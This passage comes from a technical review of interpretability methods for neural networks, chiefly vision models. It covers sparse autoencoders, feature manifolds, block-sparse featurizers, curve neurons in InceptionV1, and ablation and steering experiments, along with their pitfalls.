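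The method needs labels for every concept it separates, so it can't remove overlap with a concept nobody has thought of. It also needs many more dimensions than concepts. For five vectors of length one in two dimensions, the penalty can't fall below 7.5, and vectors pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon already have that value. The method also treats all overlap as an error, which seems wrong for concepts that share parts. Circles contain arcs, so a circle vector at right angles to every arc vector would have to exclude much of what makes a circle visible. Erogullari and colleagues allow different weights for different pairs of concepts, so an experimenter can at least relax the penalty for arcs and circles.

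Another approach, tested by Mueller and colleagues, uses a type of SAE that learns without labels, from the difference between the activations for two inputs that differ in some concepts. Its best features tracked the planted concepts equally well at every level of correlation, up to complete correlation. But steering with those features still changed the other concepts more, in total, than the intended one. The method also needs suitable pairs of inputs, which are hard to find among photographs but easy to draw, since a computer can turn a red triangle blue without changing anything else in the image.

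## Continuous properties shared by groups of units

Concept activation vectors and dictionary features both give each concept its own direction. This suits a concept that is either present or absent, but an arc's orientation, radius and position vary continuously. Turning an arc slightly should change a network's activations only slightly, so a full turn moves the activation vector around a closed loop. Such a curved, continuous set of activation vectors is called a manifold.

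The simplest such loop is a circle, on which the orientation θ has the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). One angle specifies a point on the circle, but the circle spans two dimensions. Suppose a unit projects the activations onto the direction at 30 degrees, subtracts 0.8 and applies a ReLU. It responds only to arcs within 37 degrees of that orientation, and most strongly at 30 degrees, so an experimenter would reasonably label it a detector of arcs at 30 degrees. The experimenter would have equally good reason to label a unit that used the direction at 50 degrees a detector of arcs at 50 degrees. Both labels are accurate, but each describes one slice of a continuous property, and nothing about the circle makes 30 degrees special. The row and column features of vision transformers, which each cover a narrow band of the image, may likewise be slices of position.

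### What makes a feature two-dimensional

Any two directions span a plane, so the term "two-dimensional feature" needs a stricter meaning. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) calls a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are its example of the first kind, and dog breeds are its example of the second. A circle can't be split in either way. If one coordinate of a point on the unit circle is 0.6, the other must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the coordinates aren't independent. Both are also non-zero at almost every point, so they occur together. Rotating the axes doesn't change this, because a circle has the same shape after any rotation about its center.

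Engels and colleagues searched two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, by grouping dictionary features that point in similar directions. They found circles on which the days of the week and the months of the year appear in order. The days could still be seven separate concepts arranged in a circle. In notes that Anthropic published in July 2024, Olah suggests checking what lies between the points. If "midnight on Tuesday" falls between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence of a continuous representation. Engels and colleagues report that the circles do reflect a continuous notion of time. The same check is easier with arcs, because an experimenter can draw one at any intermediate orientation.

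Olah also describes a multidimensional feature as something like an infinite collection of one-dimensional features, one for each point on the manifold, with none privileged. He leaves open whether some manifolds have a natural set of axes. That question matters for the curve neurons, whose axes come from the network itself.

### Three ways to cover a manifold

A picture usually has several continuous properties at once. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, model its activation vector $x$ as a sum:

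$$x=\sum_{i\in S}m_i,\qquad m_i\in\mathcal{M}_i$$

Each $\mathcal{M}_i$ is the manifold for one property, $m_i$ is a point on it, and $S$ is the small set of properties present in the input. For a red arc, the sum might contain one point from a manifold of orientations and another from a manifold of colours. If every manifold is a straight ray from zero, the model reduces to ordinary superposition, with one direction per concept. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) makes a similar assumption, with a separate subspace for each feature. Bhalla and colleagues use the sum as a working model and don't claim that real networks fit it.

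An SAE can use only straight directions to reconstruct a curved manifold. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish compact capture from tiling, in which different directions cover different regions of the manifold. Tiling can take the form of shattering or dilution.

| Regime | Directions used for the whole manifold | Directions active at one point | Relation between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | No more than its number of dimensions | All of them | Fire together |
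| Shattering | Many | One or a few | Exclude each other |
| Dilution | Many | Several, with much overlap between neighbouring points | Mixed |

Suppose an SAE covers the circle with eight directions 45 degrees apart, and only the nearest one is active at each point. Together the eight features preserve the shape well, reconstructing 95 per cent of the circle's variance, but the best two reconstruct only 24 per cent. No two features of an ordinary SAE could capture the whole circle, because their strengths can't be negative. Two features can reach only the points between their directions, so a full circle around zero needs at least three.

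Bhalla and colleagues tested the three regimes on artificial data with known answers. They built 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, placed them in 128 dimensions and summed them four at a time. They trained SAEs with 512 features, allowing 3 to 25 to be active at once. For each manifold, they scored how much of its variance a group of features no larger than the manifold's dimension could reconstruct. The score was best with about four active features, and allowing more led to dilution. But four manifolds together take up about ten dimensions on average, so the setting that captured individual manifolds best couldn't reconstruct most of the sums exactly.

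In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, five types of SAE showed dilution. For properties such as temperature, age and colour, Bhalla and colleagues found that reconstruction kept improving even after the number of features far exceeded the number of dimensions each manifold occupies. The features had smooth, overlapping tuning curves. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the final digit and so peaked every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. An experimenter who tested a final-digit feature only on the years 1990 to 1999 would find a single peak and might label the feature a detector of one year.

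They also compared the features of different SAEs. The features' directions matched poorly between SAEs, but their activations aligned strongly on inputs from a single manifold. The range that any one feature covers therefore depends heavily on the SAE, but the features together preserve much the same geometry.

### Finding the members of a group

If the meaning lies in a group of features, someone has to find the group. Engels and colleagues looked for features with similar directions. This can work for a finely tiled circle, because each feature points nearly the same way as its neighbours and the neighbours form a chain. It can fail when the tiles are coarse, and it fails for compact capture if the directions are at right angles. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which features fire together, using the Ising model from physics:

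$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't. The number $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires overall, and $J_{ij}$ measures the link between features $i$ and $j$ after allowing for all the others. A strongly negative link is as informative as a positive one, since two tiles from different parts of a circle should rarely fire together.

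These links separated the features for colours, days and temperature into the right groups. A simpler measure of how often one feature fires when another does also worked, but similarity of direction did not. The comparison used only three features per property. Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping an unreliable workaround, because features that respond to more than one manifold make the links less clear.

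### Replacing a direction with a block

In June 2026, several of the same researchers at the company Goodfire changed the dictionary itself. The block-sparse featurizers in *Structuring Sparsity* replace each direction with a block, a set of $b$ directions that switch on and off together. The version that the study uses most computes

$$z_g=\gamma\,xD_g^{\top},\qquad m_g=z_gD_g$$

for block $g$. The rows of $D_g$ are $b$ perpendicular directions of length one, and $\gamma$ is a single learned number shared by all the blocks. The list $z_g$ contains $b$ strengths, which can be negative, and $m_g$ is the block's contribution to the reconstruction. The featurizer keeps the $k$ blocks with the longest $z_g$ and sets the rest to zero. Two other versions learn the encoder separately from the decoder, and one of them shrinks every block towards zero instead of keeping a fixed number.

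The length of $z_g$ gives the strength of the property, and its direction gives the value. In a block of two directions that holds the circle, with $\gamma$ set to 1, an arc at 30 degrees gives strengths of (0.87, 0.5) and an arc at 120 degrees gives (−0.5, 0.87). Both have length 1, so the block is equally active for both arcs. Rotating the block's axes changes neither this length nor the reconstruction. The individual directions inside the block are therefore arbitrary, so a label has to apply to the whole block.

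The researchers first tested the method on data built from known factors. They placed 128 factors in 128 dimensions and summed four of them to make each example. Half of the factors were single directions and half were curved shapes. For each factor, the researchers measured the fraction of the variance in its contribution that the best-matching block reconstructed. The three versions of the method averaged between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the 0.99 reached by a method given the true subspaces. A standard SAE averaged about 0.53.

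That score counted only as many SAE features as the factor has dimensions. The SAE could have preserved more of each shape across its other features, as with the eight directions around the circle. The artificial data also follow the sum-of-manifolds model that the blocks assume, so the result supports the method only for networks that fit the model reasonably well. It does show that training can find the right blocks in ideal conditions.

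The researchers compared featurizers on DINOv3 by how many bits each needed to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy. Some of those bits specify which directions are active. Picking 8 blocks of four directions from 4,096 blocks takes about 81 bits, while picking the same number of directions individually, 32 from 16,384, takes about 330. Blocks save bits only if their directions are active together. The shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four directions, and larger blocks still used only two to four dimensions on average. The researchers consider the general advantage of blocks more reliable than the exact block size, because the number of bits changed little near its minimum.

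They also used controlled stimuli to attribute a concept to a block. They rendered twelve 3D models while moving the sun around and above them, then ranked blocks by how closely their contributions followed the lighting. One block tracked the amount of sunlight on the object and another the amount of shadow. Both responded for all twelve models, so it is unlikely that either responds to one particular shape. But the ranking and the comparison with the true lighting appear to use the same renders, which favors the chosen blocks. Testing them on new renders would remove this advantage.

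### One block for every curve

For curves in InceptionV1, *Structuring Sparsity* reports that one block of 16 directions stayed active at every orientation. The ten curve neurons cover the circle in separate stretches, as do the dictionary features that Gorton found in the gaps. The researchers drew curves at orientations all the way round and recorded the block's contribution $m(\theta)$, then split it into Fourier modes:

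$$m(\theta)=c+\sum_{\omega\ge1}\big(a_\omega\cos\omega\theta+b_\omega\sin\omega\theta\big)$$

A Fourier mode is a smooth wave that repeats a whole number of times, $\omega$, during one full turn of the curve. The vector $c$ is the average contribution, and $a_\omega$ and $b_\omega$ are the directions along which mode $\omega$ varies. The first mode repeats once per turn, so it gives every orientation a different value, and it accounted for 59 per cent of the variance. The second mode repeats every 180 degrees and accounted for 18 per cent, and the third repeats every 120 degrees and accounted for 12 per cent.

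A unit that reads only the second mode responds equally to a curve and to the same curve upside down. *Structuring Sparsity* uses this to explain families of curve units that repeat every 180 degrees, citing *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020). A unit that also reads the first mode, with a weight of 0.3 against 1 for the second, responds at 1.3 to its preferred curve and at 0.7 to the opposite one. Such a mixture could explain the earlier curve neurons that respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees.

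The explanation is partly a matter of definition, since any response that repeats every 180 degrees contains only even-numbered modes. The drawings may also contribute to the second mode, because a shallow arc looks much like a straight line, and any unit that responds weakly to lines will respond a little to both the arc and its opposite. Repeating the analysis with tighter arcs would show how much of the second mode comes from this resemblance.

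Higher modes also make tuning sharper. A unit that reads only the first mode falls to half its peak response 60 degrees from its preferred orientation, while one that sums the first three modes with equal weights does so at about 28 degrees. One block can therefore supply both broadly and narrowly tuned units.

### Are the separate curve detectors an artefact?

*Structuring Sparsity* attributes the many SAE features for curves to the SAE rather than to the network. In its account, SAE training penalizes each active direction. Representing a circle exactly would take several active directions at once, so the SAE learns one direction for each stretch of the circle, which reduces the penalty but introduces a small error. The poor match between the directions of different SAEs supports this view, at least for language models. Finding 20 curve features in one SAE's dictionary therefore doesn't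 show that the network has 20 curve concepts.

The argument is harder to apply to the ten neurons. *Curve Detectors* measured their tuning directly, and the network computes these responses whether or not anyone trains a dictionary. The neurons also have a privileged basis, unlike the directions inside a block. If the manifold of curve orientations has natural axes, the neurons are the obvious candidates.

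A single block that covers every orientation is also weaker evidence of a single feature than it seems. Ten neurons take up only ten dimensions, so they all fit in a block of 16. Grouping them would reduce the number of active blocks needed, because one block could cover any curve, even if later layers used the neurons as ten separate signals.

The Fourier modes also do not distinguish one continuous feature from a set of separate detectors. If ten neurons have bell-shaped tuning curves with a standard deviation of 25 degrees, identical except that each peaks at a different orientation, their joint response has about 54 per cent of its variance in the first mode, 30 per cent in the second and 12 per cent in the third. The raw curve response in InceptionV1 had 44, 26 and 17 per cent. Narrow tuning alone can therefore produce a pattern much like the one in InceptionV1.

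Their null test instead checked whether noise or the block itself created the higher modes. They kept the first mode of the input, replaced everything else with random noise of the same total size, and passed the result through the block. Each higher mode then carried about 0.04 per cent of the variance, compared with 18 and 12 per cent for the real second and third modes. This convincingly rules out noise. But the noise was spread over hundreds of modes, so almost any smooth, narrow tuning curve would also have put more variance in the second and third modes than the noise did.

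Using blocks also assumes that a property is a flat subspace, and the experimenter sets both the number of blocks and their size. Jerpelea (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, found that blocks still tile manifolds, with several blocks sharing one property. Jerpelea proposes blocks of unequal size and a different rule for selecting blocks that reduces this splitting. If the selection rule affects how many blocks cover a manifold, then the number of blocks, like the number of SAE features, is not a direct count of the network's concepts.

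Goodfire also has an interest in the outcome, since it is developing new architectures to find manifolds. It mentions them in *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, which explains the limits of SAEs to a general audience. Goodfire has released code for the featurizers, so others can check the results. Cammarata, who led the original study of the curve neurons, also worked on the new one. *Structuring Sparsity* presents blocks as one possible choice and says they will probably suit language and video less well.

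The safest description of neuron 3b:379 is that it responds to curves near one orientation and belongs to a group of ten neurons whose combined activity specifies orientation more precisely than any one of them does alone. Recording more responses can't show whether later layers use this combined orientation value or treat the ten neurons as separate signals.

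## Changing a unit to test its label

A unit's responses don't show how later layers use it. Suppose two neurons respond identically to arcs, but later layers take input from only one of them. Both would pass every test with drawings, though only one affects the output. To tell them apart, the experimenter can keep the picture the same and change the neurons.

Ablation removes a unit's contribution, and steering adds to it. For dictionary feature $j$, with strength $z_j$ and decoder direction $w_j$, the two edits to the activations $h$ are

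$$\text{ablation: } h'=h-t\,z_jw_j,\qquad \text{steering: } h'=h+\alpha w_j$$

The fraction $t$ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete removal), and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. Ablation has no effect on a picture where the feature is inactive, but steering works on any picture, even a blank one. If the network uses a feature as a curve signal, ablating it should affect how the network handles curves and little else, and steering with it should make the network behave as if the picture contained a curve.

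An experimenter could instead set $z_j$ to zero and give the network the SAE's reconstruction. But the reconstruction contains errors of its own, which could change the output. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, keep the original activations and add only the difference between two reconstructions:

$$h'=h+W_{\text{out}}(z'-z)=h+(\gamma-1)z_jw_j$$

Here $z'$ is the code $z$ with the feature's strength multiplied by $\gamma$. A $\gamma$ of 0 ablates the feature and a $\gamma$ of 2 doubles its strength.

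An ablation also needs a control, since removing any highly active feature may hurt performance. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) compares the chosen features of a language model with the same number of others that are active about as often and as strongly. On one task, ablating nine chosen features cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while ablating the controls left it at 93.6 per cent on average.

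The experimenter has to choose a value to replace a neuron's activation. Zero is a natural choice for neuron 3b:379, which is inactive most of the time. For a residual stream coordinate that usually stays near 50, zero would be extreme, and its average would disturb the network less. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) therefore treats zero and the average as different doses of the same edit and measures them on a common scale.

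### Do networks need selective units?

Early ablation studies of image classifiers measured how much selective units matter for accuracy but did not test particular labels. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* found that networks with more class-selective units generalised no better, and sometimes worse. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that single units mattered more to particular classes than random directions did, although the difference in overall accuracy was small.

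*Selectivity considered harmful* points out two weaknesses of such studies. If several units carry the same information, removing one has little effect. And ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit it had come to depend on, which doesn't tell us whether the network needed to develop such units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos, who wrote the paper, therefore changed the training itself:

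$$\text{loss}=\text{classification error}-\alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The term $\mu_{SI}$ is the average class selectivity index of the network's units, and $\alpha$ is a training weight. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity.

In a ResNet18 trained on small photographs, penalising selectivity with an $\alpha$ of −1 lowered the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. A ResNet20 trained on a simpler dataset lost only about 2 points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy, and at an $\alpha$ of 5 the ResNet18's fell to about 25 per cent. The penalty might have only moved selectivity from single units into combinations of units, so Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that these had become less selective too.

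The results show that a classifier can do well with little class selectivity in its hidden units, but they have little relevance to curve detectors. A neuron that responds equally to the curves of plates, wheels and clocks has low class selectivity, so the penalty would barely affect it. *Selectivity considered harmful* cites a 2018 study of a geometric property, in which Ukita found that ablating strongly orientation-selective units reduced accuracy more than ablating weakly selective ones.

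### Removing a feature from a 3D model

When a network reconstructs objects, an edit's effect on a shape is visible in the output, whereas a classifier's accuracy reveals little about it. Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, studied Dora-VAE, which compresses and reconstructs 3D objects. The network samples points from an object's surface and represents the object as 4,096 latent vectors, each a list of 64 numbers belonging to one sampled point. Miao and colleagues encoded 53,000 objects and trained an SAE with 512 features, about eight of which were active per latent vector.

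They coloured each point by a feature's strength to see where the feature was active. Most features were active in stripes along one axis, so they marked bands of position rather than shapes. Miao and colleagues also labelled by eye 18 features that they describe as randomly selected. Nine marked position along an axis, four marked the smoothness of surfaces facing a particular way, and two marked edges. They could not interpret the other three.

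The stripes alone might only mean that the encoder processes nearby points similarly, so Miao and colleagues tested whether the decoder uses the features for position. Feature 313 is active mainly at the positive end of the z-axis. As they gradually removed it, parts of the object at that end vanished and faded back in nearer the middle, rather than sliding there.

In another test, they removed feature 363 wherever it was active and added feature 426 at the same strength:

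$$h'=h-z_{363}w_{363}+z_{363}w_{426}$$

Both features mark regions along the y-axis. The swap moved parts from one region to the other while largely keeping their form. For example, a cobblestone path moved higher but was still recognizable as a path. This is stronger evidence for the position labels than the ablation alone, because damage to the model would be unlikely to move a path intact into the labeled region.

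The full experiment covered 848,000 ablations, 16 for each object. In each one, Miao and colleagues increased $t$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and recorded the squared error of the rebuilt object. The error typically rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The larger an ablation's effect, the more its error curve looked like a single step, usually near $t=0.5$. For ablations with little effect, the steep part came early for some features and late for others. Miao and colleagues speculate that the model shifts interference between overlapping features onto the less important ones.

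### Does the model store position in steps?

Miao and colleagues conclude that the model stores position as a set of discrete states, each either on or off. They suggest that training adjusts a feature's direction most where the feature is strongest, which would gradually confine it to one region. But an SAE can also split a continuous property into bands, as may have happened with the curve features of InceptionV1. Miao and colleagues suspect that features can tile position in many ways, which fits a continuous property at least as well as it fits discrete states.

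The sudden jumps don't show that the model's code for height is discrete, because moving the activations in a straight line can produce a jump even when the code is continuous. Suppose the model stores height as an angle on a circle, and removing a feature moves the activations in a straight line from $(1,0)$ through zero to $(-0.5,0)$. The angle stays at 0 degrees until the line reaches zero, then jumps to 180 degrees. The part would disappear from one height and appear at another, even though the circle also represents every height in between.

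The error curves have a similar weakness. If the error compares the two objects point by point, it stops growing once a bar has moved by its own width, even if the bar keeps sliding away from its original place.

A better test would move the activations along the curve formed by natural examples. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) did this with a language model, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along a fitted curve moved the answers through the days in order, while steering in a straight line produced answers far from the model's normal range of behaviour. If steering along a curve also made a part of an object slide smoothly, the model's code for position would be continuous after all.

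### A shape test that finds a position feature

The bands, discrete or not, could mislead someone who tests such a model with drawn shapes. If every sphere in the test images sits near the top of the scene and every cube near the bottom, a feature for the upper band will look like a sphere detector. This is an inference from the features that Miao and colleagues found, since they did not run such a test.

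A feature that depends only on height can still respond differently to a sphere and a cube when both are centred in the same place. Suppose both shapes have the same height and the sampled points are spread evenly over their surfaces. The top tenth of the sphere's height then contains a tenth of its points, while the top tenth of an upright cube contains 23 per cent, because it includes the whole top face. A feature active only in this band would have an average response to the cube more than twice as large as its average response to the sphere. The experimenter therefore has to move each shape through many heights and compare the responses of points at the same height. If the feature still distinguishes spheres from cubes, it depends on more than height.

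Replacing features is a second way to check a label. If adding the supposed sphere feature to a cube moves the cube without making it rounder, the feature represents position.

### From an active patch to a visible change

In vision transformers, attention moves information between patches, so a feature may be active far from the part of the picture that causes it. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a CLIP feature they call "despair". In one picture it was most active on a patch of bare floor, but when they traced the activation back through the network, it came mainly from spilled pills elsewhere. The feature fired only when the picture also contained a frowning face.

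Han and colleagues tested their tracing method by starting with a blank image and inserting patches from the original picture in order of importance. Inserting the traced patches restored the feature's activation faster than inserting the patches where the feature was most active. They also inspected 100 features in each layer. In layer 22, about 14 per cent were most active somewhere other than the patches that caused the activation. A circle feature could likewise be most active on an empty patch inside the circle. Inserting patches shows which parts of an image activate a feature, but not how the network uses that feature.

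Even when a feature is active in the right place, its label may name the wrong property, because one patch can contain a shape, a colour and a texture. Gu and colleagues tried to separate these by scaling a feature's strength and turning the edited activations back into an image with a separately trained decoder. For one bird feature, the photographs that activated it most didn't make clear whether it concerned a pale tail, the tail's pose or flight. When they increased the feature's strength, the tail in the decoded image became whiter.

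They then tested whether these edited images help predict a feature's behaviour. They gave a language model evidence about a feature and had it choose which of two new photographs activated the feature more. They used 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and image network, with five pairs of photographs per feature. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for DINOv3 features. Random guessing would average 50%.

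| Evidence shown | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that activate the feature most | 66.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| The same, plus photographs with low activation | 73.0 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| The same, plus edited images | 74.8 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

The edited images added at most 1.8 points to the other two kinds of evidence, far less than the low-activation photographs did on birds and cars. The test also left out features active on more than 0.1 per cent of images. General detectors of edges or curves would almost certainly exceed that limit, so the results don't show how well the method works for geometric features.

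The decoder adds another uncertainty, because a single edited image may show something the decoder introduced rather than what the feature represents. When Gu and colleagues edited single patch features, the target feature responded in the intended direction only 64.4 per cent of the time. The figure was 87.0 per cent when they edited features of the token that summarises the whole image by steering with combinations of patch features.

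### Asking a model what it sees in a blank image

Vision-language models, which pass the output of an image network to a language model, can describe the effect of an edit in words. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) gave such models a white image, added $\alpha w_j$ to the activations at every position in the image network, and prompted them to describe the image. Since the image was blank, differences between the answers for different features had to come from the edits.

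They tested the descriptions by having an image generator draw each one and checking whether the drawings activated the feature. For Gemma 3, a drawing made from a steering description activated the feature more strongly than a random photograph 67.5 per cent of the time. Descriptions based on the photographs that most activated the feature did better, at 72.3 or 79.1 per cent depending on how the active regions were highlighted. Combining the photographs with steering raised these figures to 78.8 and 83.8 per cent. Steering with random vectors of the same length, or with the directions of other features, did much worse than steering with the right feature, so the descriptions depend on the feature's direction and are not just what the model produces for any disturbed white image.

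Steering helped most when an object in the photographs distracted from its surroundings. One feature was described as a bird on a branch based on its top photographs, but as dense, thin branches with berries when steering was used. Steering also revealed some geometric features, including one that the model described as converging lines receding into the distance.

The method is particularly weak for shapes because Ferrando and colleagues add the same direction at every position, while an arc feature normally responds at only a few. Adding it everywhere resembles covering the picture with copies of one short arc, so the model's output might reasonably describe a wavy texture. Steering a single patch, or a row of patches along a curve, could give a better test.

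Some image networks can be connected to a generator that turns the edited activations into a picture. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies this method to a white image and reports that ordinary SAE features tended to produce noisy pictures. A recognisable circle would be useful evidence that a unit detects circles, but noise would not rule that out.

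### Turning a red square into a blue triangle

Colours and simple shapes allow a stricter test, because the experimenter can name exactly what should change. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) studied vectors for six colours and 36 colour-shape combinations in three vision-language models. These vectors are directions computed from labelled drawings, not neurons or dictionary features, but they can be tested in the same way. In the simplest method, the vector for concept $A$ is the average activation for images that show it, minus the average for all images, scaled to length one. The drawings showed each shape in many positions, so the vector should not encode position.

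To replace $A$ with $B$, they applied

$$h'=h-(h\cdot v_A)v_A+(h\cdot v_A)v_B$$

The edit removes the reading for $A$ and adds $B$ at the same strength, so there is no $\alpha$ to choose. The colour tests used real photographs and counted a success when the model reported the new colour. The combination tests used drawings of several objects, and the model had to report the new object, stop reporting the old one and still report a third object correctly. The table compares success rates, in per cent, for the averaged vectors and for vectors from probes trained to detect each concept.

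| Vectors | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, from probes | 3.7 | 61.1 | 3.7 |
| Colours, from averages | 84.7 | 88.4 | 95.7 |
| Combinations, from probes | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Combinations, from averages | 78.1 | 35.9 | 75.3 |

The probe vectors improved greatly when they were confined to the few dimensions that the colours and shapes should need, and for InternVL they then did better than the averages.

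The pentagon example from superposition shows why a direction that detects a concept well may be poor at producing it. A probe with weights $(1,-0.325)$ responds to curves and not to lines, because its second component cancels the contribution from lines. But adding the same vector to the activations adds a curve of strength 1.11 and, because of that second component, also subtracts a line of strength 0.34, which the experimenter didn't want.

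The swap can also be incomplete when the two concepts overlap. After the edit, the reading for $A$ is $(h\cdot v_A)(v_A\cdot v_B)$, so half of the original reading remains if the cosine between $v_A$ and $v_B$ is 0.5. This is likely to matter for combinations with a shared property, such as a red square and a red triangle. Savietto and colleagues found that the vectors for such combinations were more alike than the vectors for combinations that shared neither colour nor shape.

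The same overlap was also associated with mistakes the models made without any editing. In pictures of up to 40 shapes, the models more often missed the requested shape when its vector was similar to that of another shape present. Accuracy and similarity had correlations of −0.90 to −0.97. Savietto and colleagues calculated these correlations after averaging trials within bands of similarity, which removes much of the random variation, so similarity would predict single answers less well.

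### Detecting and producing

Dictionary features show the same split between detecting and producing. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gave features of two language models two scores. The input score measures how closely the words that activate a feature match the words its direction promotes. The output score measures how much steering with the feature makes the promoted words more likely. Few features scored highly on both. High input scores were common in early layers, and high output scores were common in late ones. One feature in an early layer responded strongly to "primary", but steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had come just before. Steering worked two to three times better after features with low output scores were discarded.

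Image networks may be similar. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, found that only 10 to 15 per cent of neurons and features were steerable. Steering a curve detector in an early layer might therefore have no clear effect on the final answer, even if later layers constantly use its output along with many others. The layers just after it would be a better place to look for the effect.

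### When an ablation changes nothing

Ablating a unit may have no effect because other units carry the same signal. Suppose two curve units each have a strength of 1, and a later unit computes the smaller of 1 and their sum. Removing either curve unit alone leaves the result at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Testing them one at a time would make both seem irrelevant.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) ablates features in GPT-2 on sentences where the model has to supply the right name. Ablating a feature for one name lowered the model's score for that name by 0.67 on average and hardly affected sentences with other names, which supports the feature's label. But the model was still right 98 per cent of the time with fifteen such features removed, because it had other ways to find the answer.

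A network can also compensate after the edit. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model stops contributing, another can contribute more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) points out that this makes the "true effect" of the missing part unclear. Miao and colleagues saw something similar in their 3D model, which still rebuilt a bush well despite an ablation. Some of their ablations had little or no visible effect.

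The dictionary also affects how redundant a network looks. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) zeroed the features that mattered most to a probe for actions in videos. With a standard SAE, zeroing 50 features lowered the probe's accuracy from 19.1 to 16.3 per cent. With an SAE trained to keep the same features active from frame to frame, zeroing ten lowered it from 20.2 to 10.9 per cent.

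One could ablate all ten curve neurons in InceptionV1 together and compare the effect with that of ablating ten equally active neurons from the same layer. The test pictures should differ mainly in curvature, as pictures of round and square clocks do. They should also include curves at every orientation, because AlexNet's circle channel uses largely separate kernels for different parts of a circle, and other curve units may do the same.

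### When the edit is too large

Steering has the opposite weakness, because it can produce an effect that never occurs in normal use. Suppose the reading for a curve never exceeds 3 in photographs, and a later unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{reading}-5)$ and raises the output for "wheel". That unit outputs 0 on every photograph. If steering raises the reading to 10, the unit outputs 5 and the network classifies the image as a wheel. The experimenter would conclude that the network uses the curve feature to recognise wheels, although this pathway plays no part in how it recognises wheels in photographs.

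In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) constructed examples of such hidden routes and showed that three common kinds of edit take activations outside their natural range. This is sometimes harmless, for example when later weights map the change to zero. Even an edit that combines two natural activations can leave the range. If arcs at 0 and 90 degrees have activations of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(1,1)$. This vector points to an arc at 45 degrees, which neither picture contains, and is 41 per cent longer than either original.

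Strong edits are common because weak ones often do too little. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) found that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation vector itself. But strong edits can also break the output. When Gu and colleagues steered along the raw gradient, their images collapsed once the edit exceeded about 1 per cent of the activations' total size. Edits using combinations of SAE features kept working up to about 20 per cent. The usual explanation for why strong edits fail is that later layers handle activations less reliably the further they are from those seen in training. *Why Steering Works* (2026) builds this explanation into its model of steering.

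An experimenter can guard against this by measuring a feature's maximum response to real pictures and keeping $\alpha$ below it. The effect should appear at small values of $\alpha$ and grow as $\alpha$ increases. An effect that appears only above that maximum, like the wheel in the example, is not evidence that the network uses the feature to produce that effect.

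## Comparisons with untrained networks and retrained models

A unit can respond selectively to arcs, and affect the output when edited, for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned. The preference might come from the architecture, which shapes responses even when the weights are random. It might also be an accident of one training run or one dictionary. Ranking the units of a single network can't distinguish these cases, but running the same tests on an untrained copy and a second trained network can help.

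### Selectivity without training

Random weights produce orientation preferences almost automatically. Suppose a unit reads a square of four pixels, with random weights of 3 and −1 in the top row and 2 and 1 in the bottom row. An image that is 1 in its left half and −1 in its right half gives 3 + 1 + 2 − 1 = 5. An image that is 1 in its top half and −1 in its bottom half gives 3 − 1 − 2 − 1 = −1. After a ReLU the responses are 5 and 0, so the traditional orientation index is 1, its maximum. A permutation test would not identify larger random filters as untrained either, because their responses also vary smoothly with angle.

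Random weights can produce preferences for whole objects too. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) randomized the weights of AlexNet's convolutional layers 100 times. They showed each network faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, with similar brightness, contrast, size and position. In the fifth layer, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units responded significantly more to faces than to the other images. They counted copies of a filter at different positions as separate units because the copies had different preferences. The significance threshold was 0.001 with no correction for the number of units, but chance would explain only about 22 of the 250. The units also preferred new sets of faces, but not scrambled ones, so the preference didn't depend on isolated parts such as eyes.

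Baek and colleagues also found units selective for 39 of 1,000 ordinary object categories. Categories whose images produced tightly clustered activations tended to have more of these units, and the researchers suggest that a simple layout makes such clusters more likely. Untrained networks probably also contain units selective for arcs and circles, since these shapes are simpler than faces.

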